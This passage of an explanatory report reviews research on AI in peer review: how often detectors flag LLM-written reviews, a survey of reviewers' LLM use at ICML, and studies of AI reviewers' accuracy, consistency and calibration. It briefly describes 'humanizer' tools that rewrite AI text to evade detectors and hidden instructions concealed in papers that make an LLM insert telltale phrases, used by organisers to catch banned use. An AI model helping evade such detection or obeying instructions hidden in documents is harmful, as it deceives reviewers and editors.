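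Those differences can't account for the whole gap. Suppose an LLM wrote some of the 2027 reviews and polished all the others. If both detectors flagged reviews at the same rates as in Gusev's tests, MELD's 62.7% would imply that 38% were AI-written, and GigaCheck should have flagged about 30% of all the reviews, not 16.8%. If the LLM polished fewer, the mismatch would be larger. At least one detector must therefore perform differently on recent reviews than it did in the tests. GigaCheck may miss the output of newer LLMs. MELD may flag too many human reviews. Its developers trained it on peer reviews from sources they don't name, and if these include the old reviews that Gusev used to set the threshold, the threshold is too low.

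Journals seem to be following the conferences. MELD flagged 31% of PLOS journal reviews from 2024 to 2026, and GigaCheck flagged 23%. At SciPost, a physics publisher, they flagged only 12% and 3% for the same period.

### What counts as an AI-written review?

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews of known origin. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, then had LLMs write new reviews of the same papers, expand key points from the human reviews, or polish the human reviews for grammar and clarity. The table shows the share of reviews that three of the detectors classed as AI in the harder part of the test, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts. The last row covers the unaltered human reviews.

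| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By an LLM, from the paper and the review guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| By an LLM, expanding a human's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| By a human, then polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| By a human alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero did well at separating purely human reviews from purely AI ones. The open-source detectors did worse. Fast-DetectGPT was the best of these, while Binoculars caught only about 22% of the fully AI-written reviews. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) had earlier reported that open-source detectors often catch more AI reviews only by mislabeling more human reviews as AI-written.

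Polished reviews are harder to classify. About 3% were classed as entirely AI, and these would be false accusations at the many conferences that allow polishing. Both commercial detectors can also class a review as "mixed". If a conference treated that as a violation too, the two detectors would give very different results, because Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human and GPTZero only 10.5%. Results also depended on which LLM did the polishing. Pangram classed 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, compared with 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

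Reviewers who only want an LLM to polish their reviews can also end up submitting AI-written criticisms without noticing. The LLM tends to add its own criticisms if they attach the paper, forget to tell it to preserve their points, or set a high word limit. Pangram classed around 20% of reviews polished this way as AI. Some reviewers hide their AI use with "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get past detectors. After one such tool had rewritten AI reviews, Pangram still classed 45% of them as AI and another 48% as mixed, while the open-source detectors flagged none. GPTZero caught 87%, but it also flagged 66% of human reviews that had been polished and then humanized. An honest reviewer who uses a humanizer as a precaution may therefore be more likely to be flagged.

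The second row of the table matters most for the 21% estimate at ICLR. If a reviewer reads the paper, writes 160 words of notes and has an LLM turn them into a full review, that review is usually classified as "fully AI-generated". Saha and colleagues conclude that the estimate probably overstates how many reviews were fully AI-generated.

Emi counters that reviews with more AI text had higher scores. He reasons that if reviewers were only using LLMs to express their own opinions, AI and human reviews should have the same average score. But reviewers who rely on LLMs may be more lenient, or may have been assigned better papers, so the difference in scores doesn't establish whether the opinions are the reviewers' or the LLM's. The 21% is better understood as the share of reviews in which an LLM produced most of the wording.

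### What ICML's reviewers did and what they admitted

ICML banned LLMs in reviewing in 2025. The detector MELD nonetheless flagged 35.5% of the reviews of accepted papers that year, and another detector, GigaCheck, flagged 16.6%. In 2026 the conference kept the ban for some reviewers and let others use LLMs to understand papers and polish their writing, which made it possible to compare behaviour under the two policies.

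Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of 800 reviews and weighted the results to represent the whole conference. Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy, and the rest as AI or mixed. Some papers in the permissive group also had reviewers who were under the ban, so a cleaner comparison comes from a further sample of 1,000 reviews, written by reviewers who had accepted either policy and whom the organisers then assigned to one at random. Pangram classed 48.2% of these reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban did change reviewers' behaviour, but apparently only for a minority.

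In July 2026, Kim and colleagues also surveyed people who had reviewed for the conference or overseen its reviews. Of the 1,486 who answered, 1,311 were reviewers, and 50.5% of those had used an LLM. Among reviewers under the ban, 22.5% (165 of 732) admitted using one. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% (155 of 425) admitted at least one forbidden use. The most common forbidden uses were brainstorming criticisms or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or parts of the review (16.2%) and identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Many had also used an LLM in ways the policy didn't mention, such as checking technical correctness (40.7%) or expanding notes into full text (22.8%).

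Reviewers who thought some of their LLM use may have been inappropriate mostly blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what counted as appropriate. Some were uneasy about the effect on their judgement, and one may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment." Of the reviewers who used an LLM, 76% said it saved them time. Among reviewers who explained why they hadn't used one, 62% cited the policy, 22% wanted to keep their judgement independent and about as many distrusted LLMs' abilities. Area chairs had no specific rules to follow, and 47% of those who responded had used an LLM, mainly to polish their writing and combine the reviewers' views.

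The survey shows more LLM use than Pangram's results under the permissive policy, but less under the ban. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM, while Pangram classed about 65% of reviews by the randomly assigned reviewers as AI or mixed. This makes sense because asking an LLM to explain a proof leaves no trace in the review, and Pangram misses most polishing. Under the ban, 22.5% of reviewers admitted use, while Pangram classed about 52% of reviews as AI or mixed. The survey figure should, if anything, be the higher of the two, because a reviewer who used an LLM for only one of five reviews still counts as a user.

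Detector errors are unlikely to explain this. Pangram almost never flagged purely human reviews in either Saha and colleagues' test or the company's own check, though those reviews were old and the detector's training data may have included some of them. The ban also made an exception for ordinary grammar checkers, some of which may now rely on LLMs.

The survey seems more likely to undercount LLM use than to overcount it, and the true rate under the ban was probably well above 22.5%. Only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey. Reviewers with a Gold award for good reviewing made up 41% of respondents, compared with 25% of all reviewers, although adjusting for this barely changed the results. The organisers also excluded reviewers they had caught breaking the ban. They caught them with hidden markers, which are instructions concealed in a paper that make an LLM include telltale phrases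 in its review. These phrases turned up in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban.

### How many innocent reviewers would a detector accuse?

Even a detector with a low error rate can flag many innocent reviewers at a large conference. ICLR 2026 received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. Suppose it had banned LLMs, everyone had obeyed, and it had used a detector with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would have flagged about 761 reviews. If the errors were random, they would affect about 750 different people, since each reviewer wrote about four reviews on average. If the detector instead always misclassified the same writing styles, it would flag only about 180 people, but most of them would be flagged several times, which would make them look especially guilty.

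If an LLM wrote a fifth of the reviews and the detector caught 95% of those, the detector would correctly flag about 14,500 reviews and wrongly flag about 610 honest ones. Those 610 are a concern even though only around 4% of the accusations would be false. If only 1% of the reviews broke the rule, slightly more than half of the accusations would be false.

The error rate could be much lower or higher than 1%. Pangram reports a rate of 1 in 10,000 for purely human text, which would mean about eight wrongly flagged reviews. But if the venue allowed polishing and reviewers polished half of the reviews, the 3.1% error rate that Saha and colleagues measured would mean about 1,200 wrongly flagged reviews.

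One remedy is to flag a review only when two detectors agree, as ICLR did in 2026 before alerting area chairs. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only about eight of the 76,139. The number would probably be higher, because the same bland, formulaic prose can mislead both.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes another approach, in which an institution sets the highest false positive rate it can accept and then compares detectors at that rate. Its example is a cap of 0.5%, which would still allow about 380 false accusations at a conference of ICLR's size.

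## Are AI reviews more accurate than human reviews?

The best recent AI reviews seem to help authors more than most human reviews, and they probably catch more errors. The two most detailed studies of false criticisms disagree on whether AI reviews contain fewer of them. AI reviewers are weaker at judging whether a paper is new or important. When a single model recommends acceptance or rejection, the recommendation may depend more on the model than on the paper.

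### A contest with paid experts

The strongest result in favour of AI is in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, by two Harvard researchers (King and Worthington, 2026). The paper compares AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that uses well-paid outside specialists rather than volunteers to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Reviewers read the whole anonymised manuscript and write at least a page and a half of suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

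Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, with no extra tools, to test whether it was better at the same task. In the "tuned" condition, which is closer to how a journal would use it, Claude had a prompt written for an AI reviewer and searched the web about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging began and never adjusted it to raise the scores. Even the matched condition was not perfectly equal, because the human reviewers could also open supplementary files, and Claude's training data may have included research published after the paper was submitted.

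The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Claude was not grading its own work. GPT-5.5 first decided which of seven topics, such as methods, framing or sources, applied to each paper. It then chose the better review overall and on each topic, and rated both reviews from 0 to 10. Because an AI judge may favour whichever text it reads first, GPT-5.5 made every comparison in both orders, and a review won only if it was chosen both times. A judge choosing at random would make the AI review win in a quarter of the pairs.

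King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher than the human review in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every topic. GPT-5.5 read only the two reviews when making its overall choice. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both presentation orders.

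An AI judge may rate AI reviews higher just because of how they are written. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. Turner (2026) explains in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the advantage also held among reviews of similar length. That check matters because Goldberg and colleagues found at NeurIPS that padding alone can raise a review's ratings.

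Three former editors of leading journals also each compared ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. With so few judgments, the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 95%, and the range would be wider if the editors have unusual tastes. The AI's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is probably smaller than GPT-5.5's near-unanimous verdicts suggest.

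The most direct test of accuracy was to check each review's claims against the manuscript. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections that other researchers raised online. Almost all of the papers were quantitative, which limits how far the result applies. An LLM came up with the topics for comparing the reviews, but this matters less because the AI reviews also won the overall comparisons. The editors may also not have been experts in the papers' subjects.

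The third objection is the most serious, because a criticism can describe a manuscript accurately and still be wrong about the field's standards. For example, a reviewer might correctly point out that a study has no control group when its method does not need one. An editor from another field could easily believe this criticism, and checking it against the manuscript would not reveal the error.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers, or what would happen to science if many journals switched to AI reviewing. They also did not test whether AI gives better advice on what to publish, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these 124 papers, so the study cannot show how many the AI or the humans missed.

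### What specialists thought of each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did use specialists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. All the papers later appeared in *Nature* or its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which read the original manuscripts and could inspect the supplementary files and code and search the web.

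A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist then rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2 and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

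| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Good on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

About 14% to 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer and 21% for the worst. The midpoint between those two human rates is about 14%, so the models were roughly as accurate as a middling human reviewer. If errors were independent, an author who received five criticisms from GPT-5.2 would have about an even chance of getting at least one that was wrong or unclear.

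The AI reviewers did better on significance. Their correct criticisms tended to concern something that mattered, which is why GPT-5.2 beat even the best human reviewer on the combined measure.

That lead depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. They limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. They describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could also have helped, because a reviewer who can make only five points will leave out the weakest ones. Comparing the number of good criticisms instead of the percentage reverses the result. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 from GPT-5.2, about twice as many for the humans. But the scientists chose the best human after reading the reviews, which an editor cannot do when inviting reviewers.

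About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 59% of the human criticisms that earned full marks.

Most of the AI's incorrect criticisms arose because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's accepted methods, lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, or treated minor issues as serious. An editor from outside the field could miss the first kind of error.

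Kim, Yoon and colleagues found more errors in AI reviews than in the best human ones, while King and Worthington found only a third as many in AI reviews as in human ones. AI may have improved, since King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any of the models in the other study. The studies also tested accuracy differently. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used specialists, who can recognise a criticism that fits the manuscript but misunderstands the field, so they may have counted some criticisms as wrong that King and Worthington's check would have passed. However, when two specialists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time. To separate these explanations, specialists would have to rate reviews by a newer model.

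### What authors and reviewers thought at AAAI

The AAAI pilot tested AI reviews at a real conference, where authors and reviewers had a stake in the outcome. The AI reviews were labelled as such and gave no score or recommendation. OpenAI donated the computing credits for them. Biswas and colleagues then invited authors, reviewers and area chairs to rate both the AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses.

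Respondents rated nine statements about a review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews did better on six. Their biggest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that people had not considered (0.61), suggesting better presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). The human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22), and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

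As in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, the AI reviewers found important problems but also made more mistakes than good human reviewers. The two studies seem to disagree about nitpicking, since the scientists thought the AI criticisms were more significant than the human ones. The limit of five criticisms may explain the difference, because AAAI's system wrote long reviews and many readers complained about their length.

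The survey has some weaknesses. Everyone knew which reviews came from the AI, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they favoured the AI more than reviewers and area chairs did. They may have had reasons unrelated to accuracy, since authors tend to dislike reviews that recommend rejection, and the AI reviews made no recommendation. Pooling everyone's answers therefore probably exaggerates the AI's lead.

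Among reviewers and area chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21% disagreed. But 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews assessed a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints were about nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow understanding of the research area.

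An AI may therefore be good at judging which of a paper's problems matter but poor at judging whether the paper is important. Judging a paper's importance requires knowing what specialists already believe and what would surprise them.

### How many planted flaws does AI find?

Tests with planted flaws can show how many errors a reviewer missed, which opinion surveys can't. Biswas and colleagues used an LLM to insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, with one flaw in each altered copy. They compared AAAI's full multi-stage review system with a single review prompt, and used another model to judge whether each review had identified the flaw.

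| Type of flaw | Single prompt | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All flaws | 43% | 64% |

The full system found about 50% more flaws than the single prompt. It was best at catching errors of correctness and worst at catching problems with significance, which matches the complaints in the survey. The stage that looked specifically at significance caught 53% of those flaws, but the final review included only 45%.

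These detection rates are well above those of human reviewers in experiments. *BMJ* reviewers caught 29% of the major errors in their first paper, and conference reviewers caught under 8% in Shah's experiment. The AI rates are also close to the 71% that Litvak measured for the best AI system on psychology papers. But the human reviewers read different papers with different errors, and an LLM may find it easier to spot flaws written by another LLM. Biswas and colleagues did not give their altered papers to human reviewers, so their test cannot show how large the AI's advantage is.

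Some models did much worse on other papers. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and had four current LLMs review them. The best model found 60.5% of the flaws, close to the result for AAAI's system, and the worst found 17.0%, below the *BMJ* reviewers' average. A journal that adopts an AI reviewer without testing the particular model could therefore end up with worse reviews than it had before.

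An LLM can also find a flaw but misjudge how serious it is. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), an older experiment, deliberately introduced flaws into papers and measured how an LLM's scores changed. The scores often fell only slightly. The LLM sometimes treated missing details about the method as a presentation problem when they undermined the paper's soundness. Newer models may do better, but measuring only how often they detect flaws would not reveal this kind of mistake.

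A high detection rate can also come with many false alarms, which the authors and area chair then have to sort through. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) studied this trade-off by taking an AI reviewer that raised about 17 concerns per paper and adding a step that revised the list. The revised reviews had 4.7 fewer concerns on average, and the rate of serious over-criticism fell by 7.4 percentage points. Coverage of real issues fell by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. So at least some false alarms can be removed without losing many real problems.

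### Does publication prove the criticism wrong?

Hamroun also asked the four LLMs to review the original 200 articles, without planted flaws. In 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%), the LLM recommended major revision or rejection. Since these articles had already passed review at leading journals, Hamroun concludes that the models give unfavorable reviews to too many sound papers.

Publication shows that an editor accepted a paper, but the paper can still have serious problems. Reviewers miss most planted errors, so some published papers must contain real ones. Mathematics offers a rough idea of how many. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 preprints from before August 2026. About 6% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had a minor error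 that was simple to repair. Journals may not have reviewed many of these preprints, so the rate in published papers could be lower. Errors may also be more or less common in medicine and biology than in mathematics.

A paper can also deserve major revision without containing an error. A reviewer may reasonably want another experiment, a larger sample or a more cautious conclusion. Turner describes how the psychologist Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wrote that he wished he had asked it before submitting. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, specialists judged more than 80% of the AI criticisms to be correct, although journals eventually published all the papers. However, the AI in that study read the manuscripts before the journals' reviewers had helped to improve them, whereas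 Hamroun's models read the finished articles, which should have had fewer problems left.

Human reviewers might have been harsh as well. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Nobody sent Hamroun's 200 articles to new human reviewers under the same conditions, so it is unclear how many they would have sent back. A fair test would compare the number of articles the AI sent back with the number human reviewers sent back, not with zero.

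The stronger evidence against the models is how much they disagreed with each other. One recommended major revision or rejection for only 17.5% of the articles, while another did so for all of them. They read the same articles, so at least one was badly wrong about how many deserved such a verdict. If a model gives every paper the same harsh verdict, an editor also can't use those verdicts to identify the worse papers, even if the model's individual criticisms are good.

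LLMs can also be too lenient. *PRAIB* (2026), by Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, compared five LLMs with human reviewers and found that the LLMs' ratings were too positive, according to the newsletter Scalene. An editor who relies on an LLM's verdict would first need to know whether that model tends to be too harsh or too lenient.

### Why the studies disagree

King and Worthington's results conflict less with Hamroun's than they appear to, because they concern different tasks. RapidPeer's reviewers help an author improve a draft, and a long list of sensible suggestions is useful even if the paper is already good. Hamroun asked for a verdict on whether a finished paper should be published. The same model could be excellent at suggesting improvements but poor at deciding what to publish.

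Other differences between the studies also matter. The table shows how much a result can move when one part of the comparison changes.

| What changes | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Weakest and strongest of four LLMs (Hamroun) | Finds 17% or 61% of planted flaws |
| Prompt and tools | Single prompt and AAAI's full system (Biswas and colleagues) | Finds 43% or 64% of planted flaws |
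| Human baseline | GPT-5.2 against the best and the worst human (Kim, Yoon and colleagues) | Criticisms correct 6 points less often, or 7 points more often |
| Judge | GPT-5.5 with the manuscript, and three editors (King and Worthington) | Prefers the AI in at least 99% of pairs, or 87% |
| Measure | Correctness, and all three qualities combined, against the best human (Kim, Yoon and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 is 6 points behind, or 12 points ahead |

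The choice of model made the largest difference to how many flaws the AI found. A better prompt and tools also helped a great deal, so a poor result from a simple prompt does not show what the best systems can do. Whether the same AI reviews look better or worse than human ones depends on the human baseline and the measure. GPT-5.2 was less accurate than a paper's best human reviewer and more accurate than its worst, but it scored higher than the best when the measure also included significance and evidence.

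The effect of the choice of judge is harder to assess. In King and Worthington's study, the AI still came out ahead when human editors replaced the AI judge, but its lead was smaller. The specialists in the other study rated AI less favorably, judging GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human's in 49% of cases and at least as good as the worst human's in 73%. That difference could be due to their expertise, the older model, or the comparison with the best of several human reviewers.

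The same problems make it hard to learn much from two recent comparisons at medical journals, which King and Worthington summarise. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) found that the human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) asked two editors to rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews came from an AI. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

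These studies used different sets of models and measured different things. It is hard for a single AI system to match the variety of points that several people raise, because human reviewers rarely make the same ones. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers matched only about 3% of the time, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers. Editors may give higher ratings to clear, well-organised writing, at which LLMs excel, and the cardiology study relied on only two editors. Neither result refutes the other, and neither shows whether the AI or the humans found more of the actual errors.

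## Are AI reviewers consistent, calibrated and fair?

Current LLMs usually give a paper almost the same score when they review it again. But the score depends heavily on which model the venue uses, and sometimes on the version. Models are more reliable at ranking papers than at placing them on a scale from reject to accept. Evidence on bias is patchy, though confident wording and AI rewriting both seem to raise AI reviewers' scores. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so additional AI reviews of a paper add less information than they would if the models' mistakes were independent.

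### The same paper, ten times

An LLM can review the same paper ten times with no memory of its earlier reviews, which a human reviewer can't do. In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had LLMs do this for 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, and collected nearly 14,000 reviews. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

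The differences were small. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Voss regards even a one-point change, such as from a 6 to a 7, as a basic failure in a reviewer. That seems too strict, because one stray score in ten is enough to fail. A model that gives a paper its usual score 94.5% of the time has only about a 57% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

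Any two of the ten scores would match much more often. If GPT-6 Sol's scores for a paper never took more than two neighbouring values, two randomly chosen runs matched 76% to 91% of the time. By comparison, *DeepInstructor* (2026) found that two human reviewers of the same ICLR paper gave the same score in 33.9% of 112,001 pairs. This comparison favours the LLM, since the human scores came from different people and the ten runs all came from one model. It would be fairer to compare the LLM with one person who reviews the same paper again after forgetting it.

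For a venue, it matters more whether a paper stays on the same side of the acceptance line when it is reviewed again. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had four models review about two dozen ICLR 2027 submissions twice, on the conference's scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each moved one paper across the line between 2 and 3, Gemini 4 Hydrogen moved three, and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved five. *APRES* (2026) found that LLM committees repeated their decisions more consistently than human committees did.

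A model can be consistent simply because it hardly distinguishes between papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers in Guo's sample a score of 2.

### Too lenient or too harsh?

Some studies find that AI reviewers accept far too many papers, and others find that they reject far too many. Both findings can be right because the studies tested different models. Hamroun tested four models on the same published articles, and the share that each model recommended for major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% to 100%.

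*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found a similar range among six models that reviewed the same 150 machine learning papers. Four of them rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two, Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet, did so for only 7% to 17%. None of the six came close to ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%. A researcher who tested only one of these models could easily have concluded that AI reviewers in general are too lenient or too harsh.

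Successive versions of the same model can differ just as much. The table shows the results for Guo's main sample under different versions of Claude Opus and Gemini, all given the same instructions.

| Reviewer | Share of papers rated 3 or 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
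| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

This sample is small, but the pattern held in a larger one of 183 randomly drawn submissions. Opus 4.6 rated 62% of them a 3 or 4, and Opus 5.5 gave those ratings to only 10%. Ninety-five papers moved down and none moved up. A venue that tested the February model and then let its supplier upgrade it would have had a very different reviewer by September.

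To find out why the newer version was harsher, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews, then had each version score both sets of criticisms without seeing the papers. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer one's lowered the share of papers rated 3 or 4 by 35 percentage points. The drop was the same when GPT-6.1 Sol did the scoring. It was still 24 points after another model rewrote the criticisms in neutral language, so the harsher tone explains only part of the drop.

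After the neutral rewrite, the newer version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version's. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older one's. Most of the additional criticisms therefore seem to have been real, at least according to another LLM. Nearly every paper has faults, so a more thorough reviewer will look harsher unless it also allows for how many faults a typical accepted paper has.

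### Why the scores bunch together

AI reviewers also tend to avoid the ends of the scale. The twenty models in Guo's study gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72.

The same thing happened outside machine learning, in a comparison on about 50 social-science papers chosen by The Unjournal, which commissions public expert evaluations of research. The strongest models, including GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the average human rating almost as well as the human evaluators agreed with each other. Much cheaper models reached correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. But all the models tended to pull extreme ratings towards the middle, and they gave narrower ranges of uncertainty than humans did, which is an improvement only if the ranges contain the right answer at the stated rate.

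With only fifty papers, a correlation of 0.55 could plausibly reflect a true value from about 0.3 to 0.7, so small gaps between models, or between models and people, mean little. The Unjournal's papers were also not a random sample of research, and each model rated each paper only once.

Some bunching of scores is a sign of good calibration. Suppose a model's judgments correlate at 0.5 with the average human score. Its best predictions of that score should then have only half the standard deviation of the score itself, because a correlation that weak doesn't justify extreme predictions. This becomes a problem on a four-point scale, where nearly all of these predictions round to a 2 or a 3.

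An AI reviewer's prompt can also make its scores bunch together. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that a system called AgentReview gave most papers scores between 4 and 6. This is probably because it was prompted not to give a 7 or higher before the rebuttal unless the paper was exceptional.

However, some models seem unable to pick out exceptional papers. Guo had several models review papers that had won awards at leading conferences, excluding any that the models recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a score of 1 or 2 to 16 of 20 award winners, and GPT-6 Astra to 18 of 20. When asked where each paper ranked among all submissions, GPT-6.1 Sol placed award winners and ordinary submissions at the same median, 56.5 out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon did better, with medians of 77 for the award winners and 58 for the others.

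### How a venue could recalibrate the scores

If a model is consistently too harsh, a venue might tell it what share of papers to accept. Guo told both versions of Opus that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6's rose to 92%. Each model reviews one paper at a time, so it has no direct information about how many others it has accepted.

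Better instructions can correct AI reviewers' average score without improving the choice of papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human reviewers on 7,083 ICLR submissions. According to Guo's summary, adding area-chair guidance to the prompt cut the average gap between AI and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the correlation between AI and human rankings rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

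A more promising method is to ignore the labels and use the ranking. The venue asks the model for each paper's percentile, sorts the papers and sets its own cutoff, for example at the top 30%. This way, the two Opus versions in Guo's study put about 47 of 56 papers on the same side of the cutoff, up from 32 with their raw ratings. For two versions of Gemini, agreement rose from 27 to 50 of 60 papers.

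Percentiles can also contain information that ratings lose. On a set of papers with known decisions, Guo measured how often an accepted paper scored higher than a rejected one, counting ties as half. The rate was 49% for GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings, no better than chance, and 66% for its percentiles.

Redrawing the line made the versions agree with each other but did not clearly bring them closer to the human reviewers. It couldn't do much for a model that ranked papers poorly. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores for 50 ICLR papers correlated at 0.62 with the average human score. Another's correlated at −0.01, so no rescaling would make that model useful.

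The best current AI models may rank papers better than a single human reviewer does. In Guo's study, the percentiles Opus 5.5 gave 99 papers correlated at 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, while a third human reviewer's ratings correlated at 0.23. Two GPT models also had higher correlations than the third human, but in most of these comparisons the difference was small enough to be due to chance. ICLR announces its 2027 decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has preregistered a test of the models' rankings against them.

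A venue that wants to use AI scores should keep a set of papers with trusted human ratings and have each new model version score them before adopting it. The papers should be too recent to be in the model's training data. Given only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already decided on, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and correctly named the first author of 27.

### Does it matter who wrote the paper?

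A model that has memorised papers also weakens double-blind review, because it can link a paper to its authors even when their names are removed. This is probably a bigger problem for resubmitted papers than for new ones, since Opus 5.5 recognised only two of 30 new ICLR submissions. But Guo notes that LLMs can also infer who wrote anonymised papers they have not seen before.

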